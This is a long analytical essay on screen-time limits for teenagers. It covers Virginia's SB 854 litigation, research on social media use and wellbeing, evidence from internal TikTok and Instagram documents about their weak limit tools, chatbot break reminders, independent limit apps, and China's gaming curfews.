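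Parents can also raise the cap. Some supporters don't consider this a failure, because Virginia describes the law in its brief as putting parents, "not platforms", in charge, and a parent who chooses three hours has taken charge. But if the goal is for teenagers to spend less time on these apps, it matters a great deal how many parents raise the cap. Virginia complains that NetChoice, the trade association fighting the law, never tried to estimate how many would keep the one-hour limit, but Virginia's own case for the law's benefits depends on the same missing number.

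A firm limit can reduce use even if some teenagers avoid it. Suppose 100 teenagers who would each use an app for 100 minutes a day are given a 60-minute cap, but age checks miss 30 of them and parents lift the cap for another 28. The remaining 42 each lose 40 minutes, which averages 16.8 minutes a day across all 100. TikTok reportedly found that its own tool reduced use by about 1.5 minutes a day.

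But the teenagers who get past the cap are unlikely to be a random sample, since those who most want to stay have the most reason to lie about their age or pester a parent. If the 42 who remain under the cap would have used the app for only 70 minutes, they lose 10 minutes each and the average saving falls to 4.2 minutes. That is still more than 1.5, but most of the benefit is gone, and the heaviest users get none of what remains.

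### Virginia's law in court

SB 854 took effect on 1 January 2026. The platforms declined to comply, according to the state's brief, so the law provides no evidence of how a default one-hour limit affects teenagers' use. Meta had supported the bill in the legislature, and its representative called it "an appropriate step forward". NetChoice, whose members include Meta, sued to stop it. NetChoice (2026) compares the limit to a law making people read a book "in one-hour chunks".

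On 27 February Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles blocked Virginia from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members. In her *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026), she accepted that social media can be addictive and that minors are particularly susceptible, and she found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting children. But she held that the exemptions for news, sports and the like made the law depend on the content of speech. Under the First Amendment, such a law must normally be the least restrictive way of achieving its aim, and she thought Virginia could have tried less restrictive measures, such as advertising campaigns to teach parents about the tools platforms already offer.

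Virginia replied that the exempt subjects are only examples of material a provider selects, and that the existing tools had already failed. The legal test is a problem for people who favour firm limits, because it steers a state towards the voluntary tools they consider useless. The test also influenced Virginia's defence of the one-hour limit as a "minor temporary burden" that a parent can remove by changing one setting. If the limit is that easy to remove, there is less reason to expect it to stay in place.

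The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, voted 2–1 in August to keep the injunction in place during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At a hearing in late October, one judge saw a "big brother atmosphere" in the law and suggested he would uphold the injunction, as Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reported.

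Other appeals courts have ruled in favor of laws that go further than Virginia's. In June the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law that bars children under 16 from opening accounts without a parent's consent (Law360, *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*). In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's restrictions on under-16s (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026) and found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional (MediaPost, *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules*, 2026). An earlier Eleventh Circuit ruling, which Virginia cites throughout its brief, treated the Florida law as a rule about addictive features rather than content. The objection that courts will strike down firm limits is therefore too broad, though it may prove right about SB 854.

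A settlement avoids much of this difficulty because the company consents. Keller objects that it also bypasses the public, because the teenagers whose access it restricts have no meaningful opportunity to challenge it.

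## The view that time limits aim at the wrong harm

A limit of one or two hours a day makes sense as a health measure only if spending less time on an app is good for the user. Companies object that no single number suits everyone, so families should choose their own. Psychologists such as Andrew Przybylski, Amy Orben and Candice Odgers instead doubt that we can learn much about people's wellbeing from how long they spend on an app. If they are right, limits chosen by families have the same problem as limits set by legislatures.

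### Leaving the choice to families

This argument, which TikTok has used to defend its tools, has some independent support. In the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, Andrea Howard, a developmental psychologist at Carleton University in Canada, calls social media "an entire environment", so losing it can affect people in very different ways. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews that found such differences in a UK government pilot in May 2026. Some teenagers had been planning their weekends in Snapchat groups or revising for exams with TikTok videos, and the restrictions got in the way of both. Parents can treat an hour spent this way differently from an hour of watching streamers quarrel, but a legal time limit counts both the same.

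The argument is weaker where one person's choice depends on everyone else's. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) describes a study in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much they would want to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If most other students on campus gave up the apps too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average students would have paid to take part. Unlike a tool that limits one account at a time, a shared cap can offer them that choice.

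The companies can make their argument whether or not time spent matters. TikTok's default 60-minute limit would make little sense if the company thought time was irrelevant.

### Time as a predictor of wellbeing

Orben and Przybylski analysed three large surveys of adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, also describe only a weak link. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, puts the predictive value of time at "basically zero" once researchers control for things like neuroticism and family environment. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media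 Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that the associations are small. They see potential harm in social comparison and inappropriate content, neither of which a timer measures.

Haidt and Rausch, who want under-16s kept off social media, reply that the figures are small because researchers mix unlike things together. One of their examples is Jeff Hancock and colleagues' review of 226 studies, which found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Squaring the last two correlations shows that social media use still explains only about 2% of the variation in depression and 3% in anxiety. But a small share of the variation can accompany a large difference between the heaviest and lightest users. In a UK survey of 14-year-olds, girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were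 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than one.

We can't tell from a correlation whether heavy use or poor mental health came first. Odgers has argued that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more often, or differently. Haidt and Rausch cite studies that followed teenagers over time and found that heavier use predicted later depression, though they acknowledge that some studies found effects in both directions. Both sides have therefore turned to experiments, in which researchers randomly choose who has to cut down.

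### What happened when people tried to use less

In an influential 2018 trial, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each a day for three weeks. Loneliness fell, and so did depression among the students who were most depressed at the start, but most other measures showed no difference. According to Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, the students had averaged only about an hour a day before the trial.

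Haidt and Rausch describe another trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 either to an hour of social media a day for three weeks or to their usual use. Compared with the control group, those who cut down became less depressed and anxious, had less fear of missing out and slept better.

Howard's team then tried limits on ordinary young adults, who were using social media for nearly three hours a day. In three experiments with 644 people under 30, everyone recorded a normal week, and then some had to keep their use to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers checked weekly screenshots of the iPhone's usage records. Dolan reports that people with the limit cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes a day. Their wellbeing improved no more than that of people without a limit. Of the 346 people with a limit who supplied later data, only 10% met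 it in even one week.

A fourth experiment, with 229 people, raised the limit to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit never stayed within it during the 21 days, and wellbeing again did not differ between the groups.

The experiments mostly tested the effect of asking people to use less, so they don't prove that using less does not help. Suppose that a cut from 180 minutes to 30 would improve depression scores by 0.22 of a standard deviation, and that smaller cuts would help in proportion. A cut of 29 minutes would then improve scores by 0.22 × 29/150, or about 0.04. To detect an effect that small reliably, researchers would need roughly 9,000 people in each group. So Howard's team would probably have found nothing even if using much less does help. The result is still evidence against any limit that relies on people to obey it.

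### The dispute over the average effect

The 0.22 comes from the most recent review to pool the trials, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), which covers 35 studies and 7,160 people. Two earlier reviews are *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025). All three report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.22 for depression means that the average person who cut down scored better than about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if cutting down had no effect.

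| Review | Studies | Average benefit of using less |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis | 27 | 0.09 for mixed outcomes, not clearly different from zero |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety, 0.22 for wellbeing |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 0.25 for depression |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety, 0.36 for wellbeing |

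Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that less social media would improve adolescents' mental health. Haidt and Rausch object that he pooled longer reductions with breaks of a day or two, which can leave people irritable and craving their phones. When researchers split his data, interventions shorter than a week made people slightly worse off (−0.175) and longer ones made them slightly better off (0.156). But anyone who splits data afterwards can choose among many ways to do it. Critics also faulted Rausch and Haidt's first reanalysis, which, as After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* acknowledges, averaged the studies without giving larger samples more weight. Still, the 2026 review also found larger effects on depression in longer trials, which makes the split more believable.

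A harder problem is that participants always know whether they are cutting down, so they may report feeling better because they expect to. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, points this out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026). Meta raised a similar objection to a trial of its own. According to documents that school districts obtained in a lawsuit, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. That is a reasonable worry about a single trial, but it was a better reason to run a second one than to stop. Howard's participants also knew their instructions and reported no improvement, so expectation may not explain all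 of the gains elsewhere, although people who know they have broken the limit may not expect much benefit.

The trials also provide little evidence about the teenagers whom most limits cover. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* (2026), by Monika Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers, reviews the experiments. According to ScienceBlog, the review found 40 randomized studies, none of which included anyone under 16. In a press release, one of the reviewers said that 40% of the studies had found harm or no effect. Paloma Llaneza, a lawyer who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, accused the team of inconsistency for rejecting the trials as evidence for bans and then using them to argue that the effect is small. She also noted that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee, a relevant tie that does not change the age range of the trials' participants.

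Most trials also don't show what would happen if everyone cut down together. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a new trial, warns that randomizing individuals may be the wrong way to study a reduction across society. Someone who quits Snapchat on their own loses touch with friends who still use it. Teenagers in the UK pilot complained of this, so trials of individuals may understate the benefit of a limit that applies to everyone. A forthcoming British trial will restrict whole school classes.

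### Harm to a minority

An average effect can be small because the effect is small for everyone or because it is large for a few. If ten teenagers in a hundred gained 0.9 of a standard deviation from using less and the other ninety gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.09, the same as Ferguson's figure, but those ten would badly need help. The average would also be 0.09 if thirty gained 0.5, fifty didn't change and twenty lost 0.3, and a cap for everybody would then hurt those twenty.

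The benefits seem to be concentrated among people who are distressed or use social media more. Hunt's most depressed students gained most, the trial of distressed young people had good results, and the 2026 review found larger effects on anxiety among people who had used social media more. Difficulty stopping also affects only a minority. Jason Nagata, a pediatrician at UC San Francisco, told Fernandes in an interview for the University of California that 15.5% of the 11- and 12-year-olds in his research had tried to use social media less but couldn't.

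A cap would not necessarily reach the right people. A 60-minute daily cap would not affect a girl who spends 50 minutes a day on videos about extreme dieting, but it would take two hours from a boy who spends three hours editing films with his friends. Nagata advises parents to consider not only the number of hours but also whether a child feels worse, is losing sleep or has tried and failed to cut back.

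### Night use and sleep

Sleep loss makes a stronger case for restriction than total minutes do, because the harm is easier to trace. If a teenager has to get up for school, an hour of video at 1 a.m. is an hour less sleep, whatever is in the video. According to a survey by the Pew Research Center that Haidt and Rausch cite, 45% of US teenagers say social media hurts the amount of sleep they get. The UK survey of 14-year-olds linked sleeping less than seven hours a night to a 2.45-fold risk of depression, close to the figure for very heavy social media use. (Depression can also keep people awake, so some of that link may run the other way.)

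The UK pilot compared a night block with a cap on minutes. Savanta interviewed 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before the month-long pilot. During that month, some teenagers had 15 minutes a day on each app, some had no social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., some removed the apps, and some changed nothing. Families found the night block the easiest to enforce, and it brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. The 15-minute cap had the lowest compliance. Daytime use hardly changed under the night block, and many teenagers moved their scrolling earlier or later, so the block would have looked like a failure if judged by total minutes.

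This is weak evidence about cause, because the teenagers reported their own sleep, restrictions were assigned partly by preference, and some teenagers switched to a different one. But it suggests that a limit should measure whatever it is meant to protect. ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the British government announced a block from midnight to 6 a.m. for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can turn it off. The hours matter as well, since a teenager who puts the phone down at midnight and gets up at 6:30 gets at most six and a half hours of sleep.

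### Two hours of a harmful product

Some of Meta's critics also think limiting minutes targets the wrong harm, but they blame the product. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who compared the company's cap to two hours of cigarettes, said the app is still as bad for teenagers "because of what's getting delivered" (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *You only get like two hours of alcohol*). Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's online safety nonprofit, wanted the settlement to make Meta turn off by default the recommendations that connect children to predators.

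How much a cap reduces such harms depends on when they occur during use. If upsetting videos arrive at a steady rate, a cut from five hours to two prevents 60% of them. The same cut prevents all of the harm if it starts only after the third hour, and none if it comes from one message in the first five minutes. In a survey that Béjar led at Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's cap excludes direct messages, so a teenager could still receive such advances after the two hours are up.

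A cap can therefore reduce use and still miss its purpose. A cap's failure to reduce use also doesn't prove that teenagers are being harmed. The tiny reduction in use reported for TikTok's prompt is not evidence of how the remaining minutes affect anyone. Howard's participants mostly ignored their limits and ended up no worse off than the people who had none.

Odgers thinks the better question is "how we can design these spaces to be safe, effective, engaging and supportive" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's social media ban for teens may not be the best solution*). On this point she is closer to the critics who want a new objective than to the companies, which would rather leave both the feed and the limit to choice. But trials that reduce use can't show that a redesigned feed would help teenagers. Showing that would require changing the feed and measuring how teenagers fare.

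## Limits that users can override: the platform's own tools and independent ones

A limit that users can override may fail because hardly anyone uses it, or because those who do keep watching anyway. If a share s of users has the limit on, and those users cut their daily use by an average of r minutes, then average daily use across all users falls by s × r minutes. Turning the limit on by default raises s but does not increase r.

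TikTok switched on its 60-minute prompt for every teenager, but the reduction in their use was tiny. Instagram left teenagers to find and switch on a break reminder, and only a tiny share did. When three economists gave adults an independent tool for setting their own limits, most people used it and cut their use by much more than the teenagers on TikTok did. These cases differ in several ways besides who designed the tool, so they don't show that limits work because the platform didn't design them.

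### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

A redaction error revealed to the public how little this prompt did. When Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, it blacked out the passages that drew on company documents. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, reported that Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it. A state judge then sealed the whole filing.

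According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), teenagers choose the passcode themselves, and entering it turns off the prompt for the rest of the day, however long they watch. They can also change the threshold to 40, 90 or 120 minutes.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok picked 60 minutes because its employees had found that much recent research recommended an hour or less a day for adolescents. But none of the company's three measures of the prompt's success was less time on the app. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The company was willing to accept a fall of up to 10% in teenagers' daily use, but would have revisited the design if the fall had been larger.

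TikTok then ran an experiment. According to the complaint, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use by 92 seconds a day, or 1.4%, from 6,523 seconds (about 108.7 minutes) to 6,431 (about 107.2 minutes).

If every teenager had stopped at 60 minutes, average use would have been at most 60 minutes, a reduction of at least 48. The prompt achieved about 3% of that. The average doesn't show how the reduction was distributed. One teenager in twenty may have stopped half an hour earlier while the rest ignored the prompt, or everyone may have stopped a minute or two earlier.

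Kentucky also alleges that TikTok did not change the design after seeing this result, and that it advertised the limit to adults without mentioning how easily teenagers could get past it. In one advertisement in the *Washington Examiner*, TikTok said that teenagers' accounts "automatically have a daily screen time limit of 60 mins".

ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* quotes TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replying that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He added that TikTok had launched its default screen-time limits voluntarily and stood by them. A later version of the prompt may have worked better than the one in the experiment, but Haurek gave no other figure. A Kentucky court has since refused to dismiss the case, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*.

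### What TikTok's launch rules explain

Kentucky alleges that TikTok had rules like those of the hypothetical company in an earlier example, which would not launch any break prompt that reduced use by more than a set percentage. Zhu Wenjia, TikTok's global head of research and development, reportedly agreed to accept a 5% drop in time spent by minors and excessive users from screen-time features, as long as those users kept coming back.

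These ceilings make the company's priorities fairly clear, but they don't explain why the 60-minute prompt was so weak. The prompt's effect was 1.4%, so TikTok could have launched one three times as effective without breaking the 5% rule, or seven times as effective without reaching the 10% that would have triggered a redesign.

A more likely explanation is that nobody was responsible for reducing the time people spent on the app. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes a chat about screen-time tools in which a TikTok employee wrote that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent". The tools were supposed to increase daily users and retention by making users more satisfied. A company that sincerely believes people should decide for themselves might set the same goal, but it would have less reason to advertise the tools as limits.

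TikTok's employees apparently expected little from several other tools. They predicted that a screen-time dashboard would have no significant impact because it only raised awareness, and the company later found no effect on minors. They also expected a setting that muted notifications to have no effect, because few people would turn it on. One executive called the videos that urge people to take a break "useful in a good talking point" but "not altogether effective". TikTok also had a prompt for people who had spent more than 100 minutes in the app, but Kentucky alleges that it appeared only the next time they opened it.

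One internal TikTok estimate doesn't fit this pattern. It appears in *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis, M.D., M.P.H* (Christakis, 2025), which reviews company documents for the lawsuits against the platforms. Christakis, a pediatrician at the University of Washington, considers social media unsafe for children as designed. He reports that only 0.29% of TikTok's users adopted its first screen-time tools, although 20% to 43% had said they would. TikTok then tested improved versions and estimated that they would cut minors' daily use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

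That averages 11.4 minutes a day, more than seven times the effect of the 60-minute prompt. If the estimate covers all minors, it suggests that TikTok knew how to build a much stronger tool and that this tool would have broken the company's 5% rule. If it covers only minors who used the tools, and uptake stayed at 0.29%, the average reduction across all minors would be about two seconds a day. Someone at TikTok asks in the documents whether the effect is "acceptable", but Christakis could not tell whether that meant big enough or too big.

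### Instagram's Take a Break

Instagram introduced Take a Break in December 2021. The feature suggested a pause once a session passed a certain length, but teenagers had to switch it on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a blog post at the time that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's wellbeing team, told a jury in August 2026 that very few teenagers had turned on break reminders. Novaknown's *Instagram's Teen 'Break' Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) reports that 0.18% of teenage users activated the feature in the first half of 2022, or about 18 in every 10,000. Mosseri's figure of 90% keeping it on was correct, but it applied only to that group, which leaves about 16 in every 10,000 teenagers who kept using the feature.

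Other figures from the trial are hard to reconcile with this one. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reported that fewer than 0.165% of teenagers switched the feature on and then took the break. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) described an internal document showing that usage at one point reached 1.8%, ten times the early figure. The counts probably come from different dates or define use differently, but all of them are below 2%.

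Meta's lawyer pointed out that even the low figures amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. He also denied that the company's announcement had been a sham. The team had reached its goal, he said, but he hadn't thought the goal ambitious enough. (Novaknown reports that Meta had cut its target for early 2022 from 0.6% of teenagers to 0.25%. An uptake of 0.18% would have missed even that, so Volichenko may have had a different goal in mind.)

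Volichenko's most important testimony concerned a version that Meta did not launch, which would have turned Take a Break on automatically for younger teenagers. His team argued for it but did not get approval. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, quotes his explanation: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. Volichenko also described a fear of large declines, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors.

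Volichenko's account is closer than anything from TikTok to direct evidence that a company chooses a weak limit because a stronger one would reduce engagement, since it describes both the rejected version and the reason for rejecting it. The managers' fear of turning the reminder on for everyone also suggests they thought it would work. But this is the account of one former employee, and the managers' fear doesn't show how much the default would have reduced use.

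Mosseri replied for Meta that the notifications "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that Take a Break was one of many features whose effects were meant to add up. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* quotes him as saying that its usage had since "significantly improved". He thought the early figures became "entirely moot" when Instagram made the feature a default for teenagers in September 2024. A lawyer for the states noted that this change came after they had sued Meta in 2023.

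Mosseri also told the court that "most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). But people leave most settings as they find them, so low uptake is poor evidence of what teenagers want. If it showed that they didn't want the reminder, then the fact that most now leave it on would show that they like it. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer, told the jury that the feature was "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers must switch on for every trip (Fortune, 2026). Some users seem to have wanted firmer tools. Christakis quotes internal research in which TikTok users complained that "permissive, ignorable, and unrestrictive tools are useless".

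Turning restrictions on by default solved the problem of uptake. In 2025 Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on their accounts. These users need a parent's consent to turn the restrictions off, so the figure partly measures how many teens asked and how many parents agreed. It also doesn't measure time spent on the platform, and Meta has not said how much the default reminder reduces use. Meta's settlement with the states adds mandatory pauses.

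### A safety change that TikTok withheld

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises an August 2026 Bloomberg report on a sealed TikTok document about a different kind of safety measure. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm so that the feed would stop flooding people with harmful videos. It kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky".

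The withheld measure was therefore a change to the ranking rather than a time limit, the sort of change that critics of limits would prefer. TikTok apparently judged this change by engagement too, so moving a safety measure from the break prompt into the feed doesn't protect it from the company's launch tests.

Withholding a change from a random group is standard practice and the best way to find out whether the change helps. By Bloomberg's account, TikTok was measuring stickiness, but a test on the same 15 million people could have shown whether the new feed reduced distress or exposure to videos about self-harm. A medical trial with that aim would ask for consent and have rules for stopping early.

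The group included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break its rules, and almost 10% did break them. Nobody can know from this whether the safer feed would have changed what happened to him. TikTok says it is committed to user safety.

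### Break reminders in chatbots

Chatbots have adopted the weakest kind of limit. In August 2025, OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that ChatGPT would show gentle reminders during long sessions. In a small window, ChatGPT asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can click to keep chatting. OpenAI also wrote that it measured success by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. If that is true, OpenAI would lose less from an effective reminder than TikTok would.

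California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them to take a break, and that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours of continuous conversation. The law does not require the conversation to stop.

If a reminder appears only after three hours, a fifteen-year-old who has five separate half-hour conversations in an evening may never see it. Meta's lawyer noted the same problem with Take a Break, which someone who opens the app many times a day but doesn't scroll for long would never trigger.

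OpenAI's announcement did not estimate how many people stop when they see the reminder, and neither OpenAI nor California appears to have published a measured effect since. The annual reports that SB 243 will require from July 2027 will not provide one, because they concern referrals to suicide-crisis services. The closest available evidence for predicting the effect on teenagers comes from TikTok's prompt, although it asked for a passcode, while ChatGPT's reminder asks for a click.

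### Limits that people set for themselves

In 2020, economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomized trial of an independent tool. *Digital addiction* (2026), their policy paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, describes the sample as roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. The trial covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

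The economists wanted to separate two things that people call addiction. One is habit, where using an app today makes a person use it more later. To measure it, they paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. These participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which is consistent with habit.

The other is a lack of self-control, where a person plans to use an app less tomorrow but does not follow through. To measure this, the economists gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. Using it was voluntary and unpaid, but 89% of those who were offered it set limits, and participants were willing to pay to keep it after the trial.

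*Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists' original article in the *American Economic Review*, reports that over twelve weeks, people with the tool used the six services for 22 minutes a day less than people without it, a 16% reduction. The effect faded only slightly.

The tool described in the article was an Android app that the researchers supplied. A new limit took effect only the next day. Once someone reached the limit, some versions of the app allowed no more time that day. Others allowed more after a delay of zero to 20 minutes, depending on the group the researchers had assigned them to.

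The timing of the decision may matter more than the delay. With TikTok's prompt, a teenager decides at minute 60, in the middle of the feed with the next video ready, whereas people using the economists' tool decided the day before. Someone who wants to limit tomorrow's use to an hour, but wants to continue once the hour is up, will get different results from the two designs even if both are set to 60 minutes.

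Allcott and colleagues also estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from an economic model fitted to the results and does not measure the tool's effect. Comparing it with that effect suggests that the tool removed a little under half of the use that people would rather have avoided. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%.

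Participants reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than intended, and slightly better wellbeing. They knew which group they were in, as in other trials of reduced use.

### A pause before the app opens

Other independent tools work at the start of a session. One sec, an app from a small developer, makes people wait and take a breath when they try to open an app they have chosen to use less. It then shows how often they have tried to open that app and asks whether they still want to.

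*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports on 280 users of the app over six weeks. When the pause appeared, people gave up 36% of their attempts to open the chosen apps. By the sixth week, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. Together, the two effects cut the number of times the apps opened by more than half.

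This is weaker evidence than the economists' trial. The six-week study compared people's later use with their own first week and had no control group. People tend to install such an app when they are unhappy with their phone use, and some would have cut down anyway. Riedel also developed the app. Fewer openings may not mean fewer minutes, because someone who opens TikTok half as often may stay longer each time.

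The same paper includes a randomized online experiment with 500 people that tested which part of the pause was most effective. Giving people a button to back out mattered most, while a message asking them to reflect did little. TikTok's passcode prompt and ChatGPT's reminder both appear after a session has begun, when backing out means giving up something already under way.

### How far the designer explains the difference

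| Tool | Users | How it starts | What it takes to carry on | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Teenagers | On by default | A passcode, once a day | 1.5 minutes a day less (1.4%) |
| Take a Break, 2021 to 2024 | Teenagers | User switches it on; under 2% did | A tap | No figure published |
| ChatGPT's break reminder | Users of all ages | On by default | A click | No figure published |
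| The economists' limit tool | Adults who joined a study | User sets a limit; 89% did | A delay, or waiting until the next day | 22 minutes a day less (16%) |
| One sec | People who installed it | User picks the apps | A short wait and a tap | 36% of attempts abandoned; 37% fewer attempts by week six |

The economists' tool had about fourteen times the effect of TikTok's prompt, measured in minutes. Both figures come from experiments, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiments differ in almost every other way.

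The economists' trial included nobody under 18, so their tool may work differently for teenagers. According to an internal TikTok document quoted by Allyn and colleagues, young adults have the self-control to manage their screen time but minors do not. If that is right, even the economists' tool would do less for a fifteen-year-old than for the adults in the trial. But teenagers may also have more screen time to cut.

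Whether people volunteer matters at least as much. The economists' participants had agreed to join a study of their phone use, and many presumably wanted to cut down. TikTok gave its prompt to teenagers whether they wanted it or not. In Andrea Howard's trials, young adult volunteers cut down by 12 to 29 minutes a day when her team simply told them to use less. The 22-minute reduction from the economists' tool falls within that range, so much of the effect may come from working with volunteers, whatever tool they use. But the economists didn't tell anyone to cut down, so their tool still had an effect that Howard's team needed instructions to produce.

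The tools also measure different things. TikTok measured only time on TikTok, so minutes that moved to YouTube counted as a success. The economists covered six services, including web browsers, so users had fewer other places on their phones to spend the time. Their test was therefore stricter, which makes the gap between the two results more impressive.

The average saving also depends on uptake. If the 11% who never set a limit didn't change their behaviour, the people who did set one saved about 25 minutes a day each. If a phone company offered the same tool to all teenagers in a settings menu, and those who found it also saved 25 minutes, the average saving would be 27 seconds a day at the 1.8% uptake that Take a Break reached at one point. At 0.18%, it would be less than three seconds. The independent tool would need an uptake of about 6% to match the 92 seconds that TikTok's weak prompt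 saved by being on for everyone.

So independence doesn't make an overridable limit work, but it lets a designer combine high uptake with real friction without having to explain a fall in engagement. Platforms can combine them too. The testimony about Take a Break suggests that Meta considered a default, which would have raised uptake, and turned it down because of the cost. TikTok did set a default, but teenagers chose the passcode themselves, so the limit lacked real friction.

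Allcott and colleagues propose that governments could require platforms and device makers to offer limit-setting tools, prompt people regularly to consider using them, or introduce default limits that users can adjust or turn off. They also want researchers to have access to platform data. The default-limit requirement needs more detail, because TikTok's prompt, a default limit that teenagers can adjust or turn off, would already satisfy it. To get closer to the result of the economists' trial, a rule would have to specify when users can change the limit and how long they must wait for more time.

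Device makers may be better placed than platforms to build such a tool. Apple loses little when someone watches 22 fewer minutes of TikTok. Google has more mixed incentives, since it makes Android and also owns YouTube. A limit in the phone's software could also cover every app at once.

No published study has compared the platform's prompt with a limit set the day before among teenagers on the same app, with both switched on by default. Such a study would show how much the design matters when age, choice and uptake are the same. TikTok could run it as an ordinary launch test, with minutes saved as the measure of success.

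## Limits required by law: China, South Korea and Australia

A legislature can remove the choices that made the platforms' own tools weak by setting the number of minutes, forbidding users to lift the limit and punishing companies that don't enforce it. It can do this without changing what the companies optimize for. Virginia tried this with its one-hour default, but the platforms never complied. Such laws have taken effect in China, South Korea and Australia, and researchers have tried to measure their effects.

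### China's two playtime rules

From 1 November 2019, online game companies in China could serve anyone under 18 for only 90 minutes a day, or three hours on a public holiday, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to serve minors only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. In a week without public holidays, the change cut the legal maximum from ten and a half hours to three.

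Both rules depend on identity checks. Under the 2021 system, which Wang describes in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, players register with an official ID, and the company verifies it through a national database. If the ID belongs to a minor, the game logs the player out when the time is up. Guest accounts offer only limited access. Companies that don't enforce the rule risk fines and licence suspension.

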